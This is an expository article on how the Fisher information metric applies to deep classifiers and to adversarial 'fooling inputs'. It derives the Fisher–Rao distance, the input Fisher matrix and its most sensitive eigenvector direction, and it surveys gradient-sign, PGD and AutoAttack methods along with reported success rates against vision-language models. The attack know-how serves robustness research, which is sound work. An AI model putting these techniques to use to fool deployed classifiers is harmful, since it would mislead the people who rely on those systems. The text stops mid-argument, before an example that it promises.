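# Information geometry of deep classifiers: the Fisher metric, isometry and fooling inputs

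## Classifiers, probability outputs and fooling inputs

Information geometry is a branch of mathematics that treats a family of probability distributions as a space with distances and directions. Its central tool, the Fisher metric, measures the size of a small change in a distribution. Deep classifiers, the layered neural networks that sort images, sounds or texts into categories, produce a probability distribution for every input. Changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can make such a network name a different object, often with high confidence. Researchers have used the Fisher metric to study this well-known weakness since 2017. For a given network and image, they can use it to calculate the direction in which a small change alters the output distribution most, and to estimate how small a change can be and still alter the network's answer.

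### From scores to probabilities

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, d is 150,528: one number for each pixel in each of three colours, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The network passes these numbers through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions and ends with K raw scores, one per class. These scores are the logits, z. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities p:

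pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and fox, outputs the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Multiplying every logit by 10 keeps "cat" as the answer but raises its probability to 0.99995. The output is then saturated, meaning that small changes to the input barely affect it.

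The same construction is used in models that have no fixed list of classes. CLIP, a widely used model that compares pictures with captions, computes a similarity between the image and each of K captions, such as "a photo of a dog". A softmax over those similarities then gives the class probabilities (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *What Makes VLMs Robust?*).

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions with a parameter that selects one of them. A coin of unknown bias is the simplest case, since each bias gives one distribution over heads and tails. A network's parameters are normally taken to be its weights, but these are fixed after training, and an attacker can vary only the input. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, therefore treat the input x as the parameter, so each image selects one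 distribution over the K labels. This change of viewpoint lets statistical tools for measuring how a distribution responds to its parameter apply directly to pixels.

To say how far an output has moved, one needs a measure of difference between distributions. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The KL divergence from p to q is the average, over outcomes drawn from p, of the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome's probability under p to its probability under q. It is zero only when p and q are the same. Suppose a perturbation η, the vector added to the input, moves the logits in the example from (2, 1, 0) to (1.5, 1.5, 0), so that cat and dog tie at 0.450 each. The KL divergence from the old output to the new one is 0.102. In the opposite direction it is 0.109, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, which would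 be the same in both directions.

The Jacobian J of the logits is a matrix with K rows and d columns, whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which logit i changes as input coordinate j increases. A small perturbation η changes the logits by approximately Jη. An eigenvector of a square matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only rescales, possibly reversing its direction, and the eigenvalue is the scale factor. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. For a symmetric matrix M, such as this one, ηᵀMη is largest among all η of a given length when η points along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. So when ηᵀMη measures sensitivity to a perturbation η, the worst direction is that eigenvector.

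### How fooling inputs came to light

A fooling input is an input built to make a classifier give an answer that humans would judge wrong. It is usually a correctly classified input with a slight perturbation added, and the research literature mostly calls it an adversarial example.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the discovery in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest perturbation, in Euclidean length, that would make a network give a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Finding it exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so they approximated it with a numerical optimiser. The method worked on every sample they tried, in small networks for handwritten digits, in the photograph classifier AlexNet and in a large network trained on YouTube frames. One of the digit networks misclassified only 1.64% of ordinary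 test images, but an average change of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. This change has a Euclidean length of about 1.6 across the 784 pixels of a digit. Random noise nearly twice as large caused that network no errors, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size.

Perturbations made for one network can also fool a network trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues split the digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Perturbations made for a network from the first half, enlarged to 0.1 per pixel, fooled a network from the second half 43% of the time, against 2.7% for noise of the same size. They suggested that fooling inputs sit in low-probability pockets scattered densely through the input space, as the rational numbers are among the reals. They also tried to limit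 how much a network could magnify a small change to its input. Each layer can magnify a change by at most some factor, and the product of these factors is an upper bound for the whole network. A small product would have ruled out fooling inputs, but the bounds they listed for AlexNet's eight main layers multiply to roughly 790,000, which is far too large to do so.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a rival explanation that does not require pockets. It starts with a weighted sum of the inputs. Raising each coordinate by a tiny amount e where its weight is positive, and lowering it by e where its weight is negative, increases the score by e·m·d, where m is the average size of a weight and d is the number of coordinates. No coordinate changes by more than e, but the total effect grows in proportion to d. If the signs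 of the changes were random, most of their effects would cancel, and the typical total would grow only with the square root of d. For the photograph described above, the two effects differ by a factor of nearly 400. On this account, neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions of very many variables.

The account led to a cheap attack. Compute the gradient of the loss, which is the list of rates at which the training error rises with each input coordinate, and take one step of size e in each coordinate according to the gradient's sign:

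η = e · sign(∇ₓL)

This is the gradient-sign step. With e at 0.007, about the smallest brightness step an 8-bit image can store, it changed an image's label in GoogLeNet, a leading photograph classifier at the time. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger e of 0.25 and made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

The linear account is not literally correct. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space, but their slope changes where two regions meet, so the strict form of the theory requires an image and its gradient-sign version to lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test in which the two lay in different regions and the path between them crossed more region boundaries than paths in random directions did. Many small contributions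 can still add up to a large change in the output, however, and a one-step attack only needs the gradient to stay fairly accurate over a short distance.

### Size limits, attacks and training against them

A perturbation's size has two standard measures. The L2 length is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared coordinate changes. The L∞ length is the largest change to any one coordinate. An L∞ limit of 4/255 lets each colour value of each pixel change by at most four levels on the standard 256-level scale. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the customary limits, which are 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and either 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10 (tiny images in ten classes). The two kinds of limit are not interchangeable, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates and a perturbation that changes every one by the full 8/255 has an L2 length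 of 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 limit.

A single gradient step is a crude way to search for a fooling input within a limit on the perturbation's size. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. After each step, it moves the result back to the nearest point within the limit and computes a new gradient there. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses, which led the researchers to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

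Projected gradient descent (PGD) is not always a reliable test of robustness. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and others to saturation. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p of the correct class, and its gradient approaches zero as that probability approaches one. On one CIFAR-10 model, extreme outputs made the gradient zero in almost every coordinate, so PGD made no progress and the model looked robust. Dividing all the logits by a positive constant, which doesn't change the predicted classes, made the attack effective again.

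Their remedy, AutoAttack, is now the standard test. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them using a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The third searches for the nearest misclassified point, and the fourth uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found less robustness than the original papers reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. A robustness figure measured with an attack is therefore an upper estimate, since a stronger attack could lower it.

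The most durable defence turns the attack into a lesson. In adversarial training, each round of learning perturbs the training inputs so as to raise the current model's loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed inputs. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one problem with two layers:

minimise over the weights: the average of [ maximum over allowed η of L(x + η, y) ]

Here y is the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried the idea with the gradient-sign step and cut their digit network's error on such inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more, since random perturbations seldom point in a harmful direction.

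### How current models fare

Small changes to an image still fool current models, including those trained to resist them. Bunzel compiled results for 186 such models published up to 2024. On ImageNet, they classify an average of 73.1% of unaltered images correctly, and 46.7% under AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.3% under attack. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four strong ImageNet classifiers. The best one's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 62.3% under AutoAttack, with no colour value changed by more than 4/255.

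Adversarial training also falls short of giving classifiers human-like vision. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of their four classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, but this is weak evidence because exactly one classifier in a disagreeing pair matches each choice. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

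Models without such training do worse. When Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack at 4/255 against the standard version of CLIP, its accuracy on images of everyday objects was 0%.

Large commercial vision-language models are harder to attack because outsiders can't see their weights or gradients, but they are still vulnerable. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) altered 100 images to try to make a model describe a different image chosen by the attacker. Their success rate depended heavily on how much they were allowed to change each image.

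| L∞ limit | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | at most 5% |
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |

The top row uses a lenient standard that requires only a moderate similarity between the description and the target. With a stricter threshold, the rates at 16/255 fall to 45%, 40% and 11%. In a closely related version of the attack, however, human judges agreed with the automatic scoring in 93.7% of the 300 cases they checked. The low rates at 4/255 are only weak evidence that the models resist perturbations of that size, because the attackers had no access to the models' internals and were trying to produce one chosen description, which is much harder than causing any error.

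Small open models differ just as widely. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports attack success rates above 45% for Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger limits and around 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision. Given what Croce and Hein found, a single attack's failure against one model is weak evidence that the model is safe.

A success rate counts the failures that the tester's chosen search method finds at a perturbation size fixed in advance. Zhao and colleagues posed a more exact problem, which is to find the perturbation η of a given small Euclidean length ε that maximizes the KL divergence between the outputs at x and x + η. This leads to a second question of how small a perturbation can be and still change a given model's answer for a given input.

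## The Fisher metric: measuring distance between predicted distributions

The Fisher metric assigns a length to each very small change in a distribution. Adding these lengths along a path gives the path's length, and the length of the shortest path between two distributions is a true distance between them. Unlike KL divergence, this distance is the same in both directions.

### The length of a small change

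Suppose a classifier's output moves from p to p + u. The entries of u are the changes in the K class probabilities. They add up to zero, because the probabilities always total one. Under the Fisher metric, the squared length of the change is

‖u‖² = Σᵢ uᵢ²/pᵢ

Caticha (2014), in *The Basics of Information Geometry*, derives this formula by asking how easily an observer could tell the two distributions apart. The relative change in the probability of class i is uᵢ/pᵢ. Its average, weighted by the class probabilities, is always zero because Σ pᵢ(uᵢ/pᵢ) = Σ uᵢ = 0. The weighted average of its square is Σ uᵢ²/pᵢ, which is zero only if no probability has changed. When this number is small, labels drawn from one distribution look much like labels drawn from the other.

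Dividing by pᵢ makes a change to an unlikely class count for more. With two classes, a step from 0.50 to 0.51 in the first probability has squared length 0.0001/0.50 + 0.0001/0.50 = 0.0004, so its length is 0.020. A step from 0.01 to 0.02 has squared length 0.0001/0.01 + 0.0001/0.99, or about 0.0101, so its length is about 0.10. But the formula is exact only for infinitesimal steps, and this step doubles the first probability. Adding up many tiny steps gives a length of 0.083, still about four times the length of the step from 0.50 to 0.51.

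Coin tosses show why this is reasonable. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 1% of the time from one that lands heads 2% of the time takes about 400 tosses if the difference must reach two standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of a chance deviation). Distinguishing 50% from 51% to the same standard takes about 10,000 tosses. In general, after n tosses, the difference between two nearby biases, measured in standard errors, is √n times the Fisher length between them.

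### The distributions as part of a sphere

Replacing each probability pᵢ with sᵢ = 2√pᵢ turns this metric into the ordinary Euclidean metric. The squares of the new coordinates add up to 4Σpᵢ = 4, so every distribution becomes a point on a sphere of radius 2. None of the coordinates is negative, so the distributions cover only a quarter of a circle for two classes and an eighth of a sphere for three.

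The derivative of 2√p is 1/√p, so a small change uᵢ in pᵢ changes sᵢ by uᵢ/√pᵢ. The ordinary squared length of the change in s is then Σ uᵢ²/pᵢ, which is the squared length under the Fisher metric. The square-root map is therefore an isometry, a map that preserves lengths. *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher–Rao Distance* (Miyamoto, Meneghetti and colleagues, 2023) gives a full proof and notes that the map also extends the metric to distributions with some zero probabilities, where the original formula would divide by zero. A softmax output never contains an exact zero, but a completely certain prediction, which does, is a useful limiting case.

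The shortest path between two points on a sphere is an arc of a great circle, and its length is the radius times the angle between the points as seen from the centre. The cosine of that angle is the dot product of the two points divided by the square of the radius, or Σ√(pᵢqᵢ). This gives the Fisher–Rao distance:

d(p, q) = 2 arccos Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

Since no coordinate is negative, the angle is at most π/2 and the distance is at most π. Two distributions are π apart when no class has positive probability in both, for example when one gives "cat" probability 1 and the other gives "dog" probability 1.

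Gradually mixing q into p also leads from p to q, but with three or more classes this route is usually longer than the arc, which is the shortest path. *How Inefficient Is Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) proves that the mixing route is at most π/(2√2) times as long as the arc, or about 11% longer.

With two classes, the output depends only on the difference h between the two logits. *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization* (Picot, Messina and colleagues, 2021) shows that the Fisher-Rao distance between the outputs at h and h′ is 2|arctan(e^(h′/2)) − arctan(e^(h/2))|, which is never more than half the change in h. Raising h from 0 to 2 moves the output by 0.87. Raising it from 10 to 12 moves the output by only 0.009, because one class already has a probability close to 1.

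### Comparison with other measures

Two other common measures, Euclidean distance and total variation (half the sum of the absolute changes), work directly on the probabilities. The table compares them with KL divergence and the Fisher–Rao distance on the two steps described above, and on the earlier example in which the probabilities of cat, dog and fox moved from (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) to (0.450, 0.450, 0.100).

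| Measure | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.01 to 0.02 | Cat, dog and fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.298 |
| Total variation | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.215 |
| KL divergence, old to new | 0.00020 | 0.0031 | 0.102 |
| KL divergence, new to old | 0.00020 | 0.0039 | 0.109 |
| Half the squared Fisher–Rao distance | 0.00020 | 0.0035 | 0.105 |
| Fisher–Rao distance | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.458 |

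Euclidean distance and total variation give the first two steps the same size, although the second is far easier to detect from samples. KL divergence gives them different sizes, and in each column half the squared Fisher–Rao distance is close to both KL values. As any two distributions approach each other, the KL divergence in either direction approaches half the squared Fisher–Rao distance.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested this approximation on 11 language models. It used the Fisher metric to predict the KL divergence between a model's output distributions before and after a small change to its activations, the numbers passed between layers. Over 99 measurements, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

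When two distributions are far apart, the KL divergence can grow without limit while the Fisher–Rao distance barely changes. The KL divergence from an even split between two classes to a split of 0.999999 and 0.000001 is 6.2. Lowering the smaller probability to one in a trillion raises the divergence to 13.1, but the Fisher–Rao distance is about 1.57 in both cases. Picot and colleagues prove that 1 − cos(d/2) is at most half the KL divergence, where d is the Fisher–Rao distance, so a small KL divergence guarantees a small distance.

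### Chentsov's theorem and its limits

The metric is named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, whose work in the 1920s supplied two of the main ideas behind it: Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown parameter, and the sufficient statistic, a summary of the data that loses no information about which distribution in a family produced them. Harold Hotelling suggested using Fisher information to define shortest-path distances in 1930, and C. R. Rao developed the idea in an influential 1945 paper. Nikolai Chentsov's book, published in Russian in 1972 and in English in 1982, proved that the metric is essentially unique. Shun'ichi Amari then did much to turn the subject into a general theory, which he and Hiroshi Nagaoka set out in *Methods of Information Geometry* (2000).

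Caticha illustrates Chentsov's central premise with a loaded die. Faces 1, 2 and 3 each have probability θ/3, and faces 4, 5 and 6 each have probability (1 − θ)/3. Knowing whether a roll was low or high gives as much information about θ as knowing the exact face, so "low or high" is a sufficient statistic, and the die is equivalent to a coin with bias θ. A sensible metric should therefore give a small change in θ the same length for the die and the coin, as the Fisher metric does. For a change of size t, the three low faces contribute 3 × (t/3)²/(θ/3) = t²/θ to the squared length, the same as heads for the coin. Under Euclidean distance, the change is shorter for the die than for the coin by a factor of √3.

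Chentsov's theorem is about Riemannian metrics, in which the squared length of a small change u to a distribution p is a quadratic expression in u that varies smoothly with p. If there is such a metric on the distributions for every finite number of outcomes, and replacing the outcomes with a sufficient statistic never changes a length, then the metric must be the Fisher metric or a constant multiple of it. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (Dowty, 2017) describes later versions that cover continuous outcomes, but the original is enough for a classifier with K classes.

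*An Extended Čencov-Campbell Characterization of Conditional Information Geometry* (Lebanon, 2012) uses a proof method from L. L. Campbell's 1986 work. The simplest case has n equally likely outcomes. Renaming them loses no information, so the metric must treat them all alike. If the probability of outcome i changes by uᵢ, the squared length of the change must therefore be cₙΣuᵢ², where cₙ is a constant that may depend on n. Splitting each outcome into m equal parts turns each uᵢ into m changes of uᵢ/m, which divides the sum of squares by m. To keep lengths the same, cₙ must be proportional to n, so cₙ = cn for some fixed c.

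Splitting the outcomes unequally then deals with other distributions. For (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), dividing the outcomes into three, two and one parts gives six equally likely outcomes. The squared length of a change u is then

6c(u₁²/3 + u₂²/2 + u₃²) = c(u₁²/(1/2) + u₂²/(1/3) + u₃²/(1/6))

which is c times the Fisher formula. The same trick works for any distribution whose probabilities are fractions, and smoothness covers the rest.

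Each premise is needed. If the number of classes is fixed, the second premise requires little more than that renaming the classes leaves lengths unchanged, which is also true of Euclidean distance. Requiring a quadratic form rules out total variation, which gives the coin and the die the same length but is not quadratic. This requirement is also useful in practice, because the eigenvectors of a quadratic form identify the direction of greatest change. The value of c is a convention. Setting c to 1 gives a sphere of radius 2, while setting it to 1/4 would give a sphere of radius 1 and halve every distance.

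The Fisher metric is also the only metric, again up to scale, under which discarding information never increases a length, as *The Fisher metric as a metric on the cotangent bundle* (2023) notes. If a classifier merges "cat" and "dog" into a single class, "pet", the length of the change in the earlier example shrinks from 0.458 to 0.035, because nearly all of that change was a shift of probability from cat to dog.

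Lebanon points out that Chentsov's theorem covers single distributions, whereas a classifier is a conditional model, with a separate distribution for each input. His extension of the theorem shows that, for a finite set of inputs, similar invariance conditions lead to the sum of the Fisher metrics for the separate inputs, up to a constant. The original theorem is enough for the search for fooling inputs, which compares individual output distributions.

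The theorem does not specify how to measure a change to an image. *Adversarial Robustness with Partial Isometry* (Shi-Garrier, Bouaynaya and Delahaye, 2024) uses it to justify the Fisher metric for outputs, but chooses Euclidean length for inputs separately, on the grounds that nearby inputs should be indistinguishable to a person. Euclidean length only roughly matches what people notice. For example, shifting a photograph of a striped shirt by one pixel can alter thousands of pixel values without any visible effect. Measuring the size of an input change differently could change which perturbation is worst, even with the same Fisher metric.

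The metric also does not depend on what the classes mean. If "basset hound" and "truck" start with equal probabilities, moving a given amount of probability from "beagle" to either one covers the same distance, even though most people would consider "truck" the much worse mistake.

### The distance to a tie

The Fisher–Rao margin, δ, is the distance from an output distribution to the nearest one in which another class ties for first place. Another class must tie with the leading one before the classifier's answer can change, so an output that moves by less than δ keeps the same leading class.

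Let p₁ and p₂ be the two largest probabilities. On the sphere, the two classes tie where s₁ = s₂. For three classes this condition describes a plane through the centre of the sphere, and for more classes it describes the higher-dimensional equivalent. The straight-line distance from s to this plane is (s₁ − s₂)/√2, or √2(√p₁ − √p₂). On a sphere of radius 2, a point at an angle θ from the plane is 2 sin θ away from it in a straight line, and the arc between them has length 2θ. Equating the two expressions for the straight-line distance gives

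δ = 2 arcsin((√p₁ − √p₂)/√2)

A tie with any less likely class is at least as far away, because its square root is no larger than √p₂.

For p = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), the square roots of the top two probabilities are 0.949 and 0.283. Their difference divided by √2 is 0.471, which gives a margin of about 0.98. The nearest tie is at about (0.487, 0.487, 0.026), found by replacing s₁ and s₂ with their average and then rescaling all the coordinates to return to the sphere.

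The margin depends on the probabilities of the two most likely classes. If the leading class has probability 0.50 and ten others have 0.05 each, the margin is about 0.70, but if a single rival also has 0.50, the margin is zero. The largest possible margin, for any number of classes, is 2 arcsin(1/√2) = π/2, or about 1.57, which occurs when the prediction is certain (p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0).

The same formula follows from a lemma that Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* to guarantee the answer of a classifier that takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image. The lemma gives the least Rényi divergence between two distributions with different leading classes, using only the top two probabilities. Rényi divergences are a family indexed by an order α, with KL divergence as the limit when α approaches 1. The paper states the lemma for orders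 above 1, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) restates the resulting guarantee for every positive order. At order 1/2 the divergence is −2 log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which depends only on the Fisher–Rao distance, and the bound becomes exactly δ.

Shi-Garrier and colleagues define the margin in essentially the same way, but the penalty they add during training uses a simpler upper bound, the distance from p to the uniform distribution:

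δ ≤ 2 arccos Σᵢ √(pᵢ/K)

The distance to the uniform distribution is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest tie, because all K classes tie there. With two classes, the uniform distribution is the only tie, so the bound is exact. With more classes, the bound can be much too large. For (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) it gives about 1.31, while the true distance is 0.98. For a prediction that puts all its probability on one class, it gives about 2.50 with ten classes and 3.08 with a thousand, but the true distance is 1.57 in both cases. For (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), where two classes are already tied, it gives 0.95 instead of 0. These overestimates are unsafe because they make the answer look harder to change than it is. The exact distance is no harder to compute, since it needs only the top two probabilities.

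Even the exact margin does not measure robustness by itself. In the cat, dog and fox example, the original logits (2, 1, 0) give a margin of 0.46, and multiplying them by 10 raises it to 1.56. But multiplying a network's logits by 10 for every input changes neither its answers nor the smallest perturbation that changes any of them. The same perturbation still produces a tie because it now moves the output further.

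## Carrying the metric back to the inputs

The Fisher metric measures the length of a change in the output, but an attacker changes the input. For a small input perturbation η, the input Fisher matrix G(x) gives the squared length of the resulting output change as ηᵀG(x)η.

### From logits to pixels

The derivation goes through the logits. Let w be a small change in the logits, and let w̄ = Σ pⱼwⱼ be the average of its entries, weighted by the class probabilities. Differentiating softmax shows that the probability of class i changes by

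uᵢ = pᵢ(wᵢ − w̄)

A class therefore gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average. Putting these changes into the Fisher formula Σ uᵢ²/pᵢ gives

Σ pᵢ(wᵢ − w̄)² = wᵀBw, with B = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ppᵀ has pᵢpⱼ in row i and column j. As *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) points out, wᵀBw is the variance of the entries of w under the distribution p. The output therefore changes only if the logits change by different amounts, and changes to the logits of unlikely classes have little effect.

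A small perturbation changes the logits by about Jη. Replacing w with Jη gives the input Fisher matrix:

G(x) = JᵀBJ

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, used this formula to study networks that classify handwritten digits. They gradually blended an image of one digit into an image of another and computed the output length of each small step. The length rose where the class probabilities switched from one digit to the other.

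The matrix has a second form. Let gₖ be the gradient of log pₖ with respect to the input. Then gₖ·η is approximately the relative change in pₖ, and the squared Fisher length is the weighted average of the squared relative changes, Σ pₖ(gₖ·η)². Therefore

G(x) = Σₖ pₖgₖgₖᵀ

This form is convenient because standard software computes each gₖ directly. The same matrix appears as the "data information matrix" in *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds* (2024) and as the "local data matrix" in *Model-centric Data Manifold* (2021). Taking the derivatives with respect to the network's weights instead gives the weight Fisher matrix.

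### The approximation to KL divergence

If a perturbation changes the logits by w, the KL divergence from the old output to the new one is exactly

KL(p(x)‖p(x+η)) = log Σ pᵢ exp(wᵢ) − Σ pᵢwᵢ

For small w, the first term equals the mean of w, plus half its variance, plus terms of third order and higher. The mean cancels against the second term, which leaves ½wᵀBw. Replacing w with Jη gives

KL(p(x)‖p(x+η)) ≈ ½ηᵀG(x)η

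A network is usually curved, so the true logit change differs from Jη by an amount that grows with the square of η. This difference affects the variance only at third order, so it does not change the formula. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which applies the formula to the tokens a language model reads, concludes that G is the exact matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence at η = 0, although computing G requires only first derivatives of the network.

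For a perturbation of realistic size, the approximation is accurate only if J stays nearly constant between x and x + η and the logits move little relative to one another. *Ghosts of Softmax* (2026) gives a bound for the second condition. Let Δ be the largest entry of w minus the smallest. If w is exactly Jη, the quadratic formula differs from the KL divergence from the new output to the old by at most Δ³/(18√3). The same argument gives half that bound, about 0.016Δ³, for the direction used here. This keeps the error below 0.00002 when Δ is 0.1, but allows errors up to about 0.016 when Δ is 1 and 0.43 when Δ is 3.

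To change the classifier's answer, a fooling input must close the gap between the top two logits, which is log(p₁/p₂). If the top class is a thousand times as likely as the second most likely, Δ must be at least 6.9. The quadratic formula still describes the start of the path to a different answer, but it can be badly wrong by the end.

A cruder bound holds at any distance. *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (2026), a study of approximation errors in transformers, proves that the KL divergence is at most a quarter of the squared Euclidean length of w.

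Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, measured the error of the quadratic formula on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with no colour value changed by more than 8/255. The errors for the four networks they tested ranged from 0.00003 to 0.0017. They judged these negligible because each was less than a thousandth of the largest eigenvalue of G. That is the wrong comparison, because the error should be small relative to the KL divergence itself. Picozzi's test on language models is better evidence because it compared predicted and measured divergences directly.

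### The most sensitive direction

G is symmetric, so it has d perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d of length 1. Their eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are never negative, because ηᵀGη is a squared length. Any perturbation is a sum of components aᵢvᵢ, and if its Euclidean length is ε, the squares of the aᵢ add up to ε². Then

ηᵀGη = Σ λᵢaᵢ² ≤ λ₁ Σ aᵢ² = λ₁ε²

The two sides are equal when η = εv₁. To leading order, then, a perturbation of length ε changes the output most when it points along the top eigenvector, and it causes a KL divergence of ½λ₁ε². Zhao and colleagues reached the same answer with a Lagrange multiplier.

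The formula gives the same value for v₁ and −v₁, but one of them may make the classifier more confident in the right answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore check whether the step has raised the loss, and reverse the step if it hasn't.

With two classes, the eigenvector gives the same direction, up to sign, as an ordinary gradient. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (Sengupta and Anastasio, 2026) shows that G = p₁p₂∇s∇sᵀ in this case, where s is the difference between the two logits. The only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue lies along ∇s, and so does the gradient of the loss. The two methods can differ only when there are at least three classes.

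The result also depends on measuring perturbations by Euclidean length. In *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute the top eigenvector v₁ but then move every coordinate by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its entry in v₁. For two classes, this step and its reverse both maximise ηᵀGη under an L∞ limit. For more classes, the step is a heuristic because it need not maximise ηᵀGη.

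### Responsive and ignored directions

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the output unchanged, so B has an eigenvalue of zero. This is its only zero eigenvalue, because the variance of w is zero only when all its entries are equal. B therefore has rank K−1. The rank of G = JᵀBJ cannot exceed that of B, so G has at most K−1 positive eigenvalues.

This splits the input space at x in two. The ignored directions are those in which ηᵀGη is zero, and the responsive directions are perpendicular to them. Most directions are ignored whenever an input has many more coordinates than there are classes:

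| Data | Coordinates | Classes | Responsive, at most | Ignored, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 10 | 9 | 775 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 10 | 9 | 3,063 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 100 | 99 | 2,973 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1,000 | 999 | 149,529 |
| Chest X-rays | 1,048,576 | 2 | 1 | 1,048,575 |

The chest X-rays are from Sengupta and Anastasio, whose classifiers detect an enlarged heart.

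The split helps explain why random noise is much less harmful than a chosen perturbation. A random direction in d dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, and the squared cosine of the angle between them averages 1/d. The average of ηᵀGη over random perturbations of length ε is therefore ε² times the sum of the eigenvalues of G, divided by d. On CIFAR-10, this is at most 9/3,072 of the maximum, or about 1/341. Since ηᵀGη is a squared length, typical noise moves the output at most about 1/18 as far as an equally long perturbation along the top eigenvector.

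A direction is "ignored" only for very small steps. The ignored directions usually change from one input to the next, so a long straight step along one of them can still alter the output. *Adversarial attacks on neural networks through canonical Riemannian foliations* (2022) explains that the output distribution stays the same along a path that follows these directions as they change.

### A bound on the largest eigenvalue

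The largest eigenvalue of G depends on how strongly the logits respond to the input and how strongly the probabilities respond to the logits. Let ‖J‖ be the largest factor by which J can lengthen a vector. Then

λ₁ ≤ 2 maxₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) ‖J‖² ≤ ½‖J‖²

To prove this, take a perturbation η of length 1. By the previous argument, applied to B, (Jη)ᵀB(Jη) is at most the largest eigenvalue of B times the squared length of Jη, and that squared length is at most ‖J‖². Gershgorin's theorem bounds the eigenvalues of B. It says that every eigenvalue of a matrix lies in a disc centred on one of the diagonal entries, with a radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. In row k of B, the diagonal entry is pₖ(1 − pₖ). The other entries are −pₖpⱼ, and their absolute values also add up to pₖ(1 − pₖ), so no eigenvalue can exceed the largest value of 2pₖ(1 − pₖ). Since p(1 −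 p) is never more than ¼, the eigenvalues of B are at most ½.

Zhang and colleagues give this proof in an appendix. The theorem in their main text omits the factor of 2, and the example below shows that the bound is false without it.

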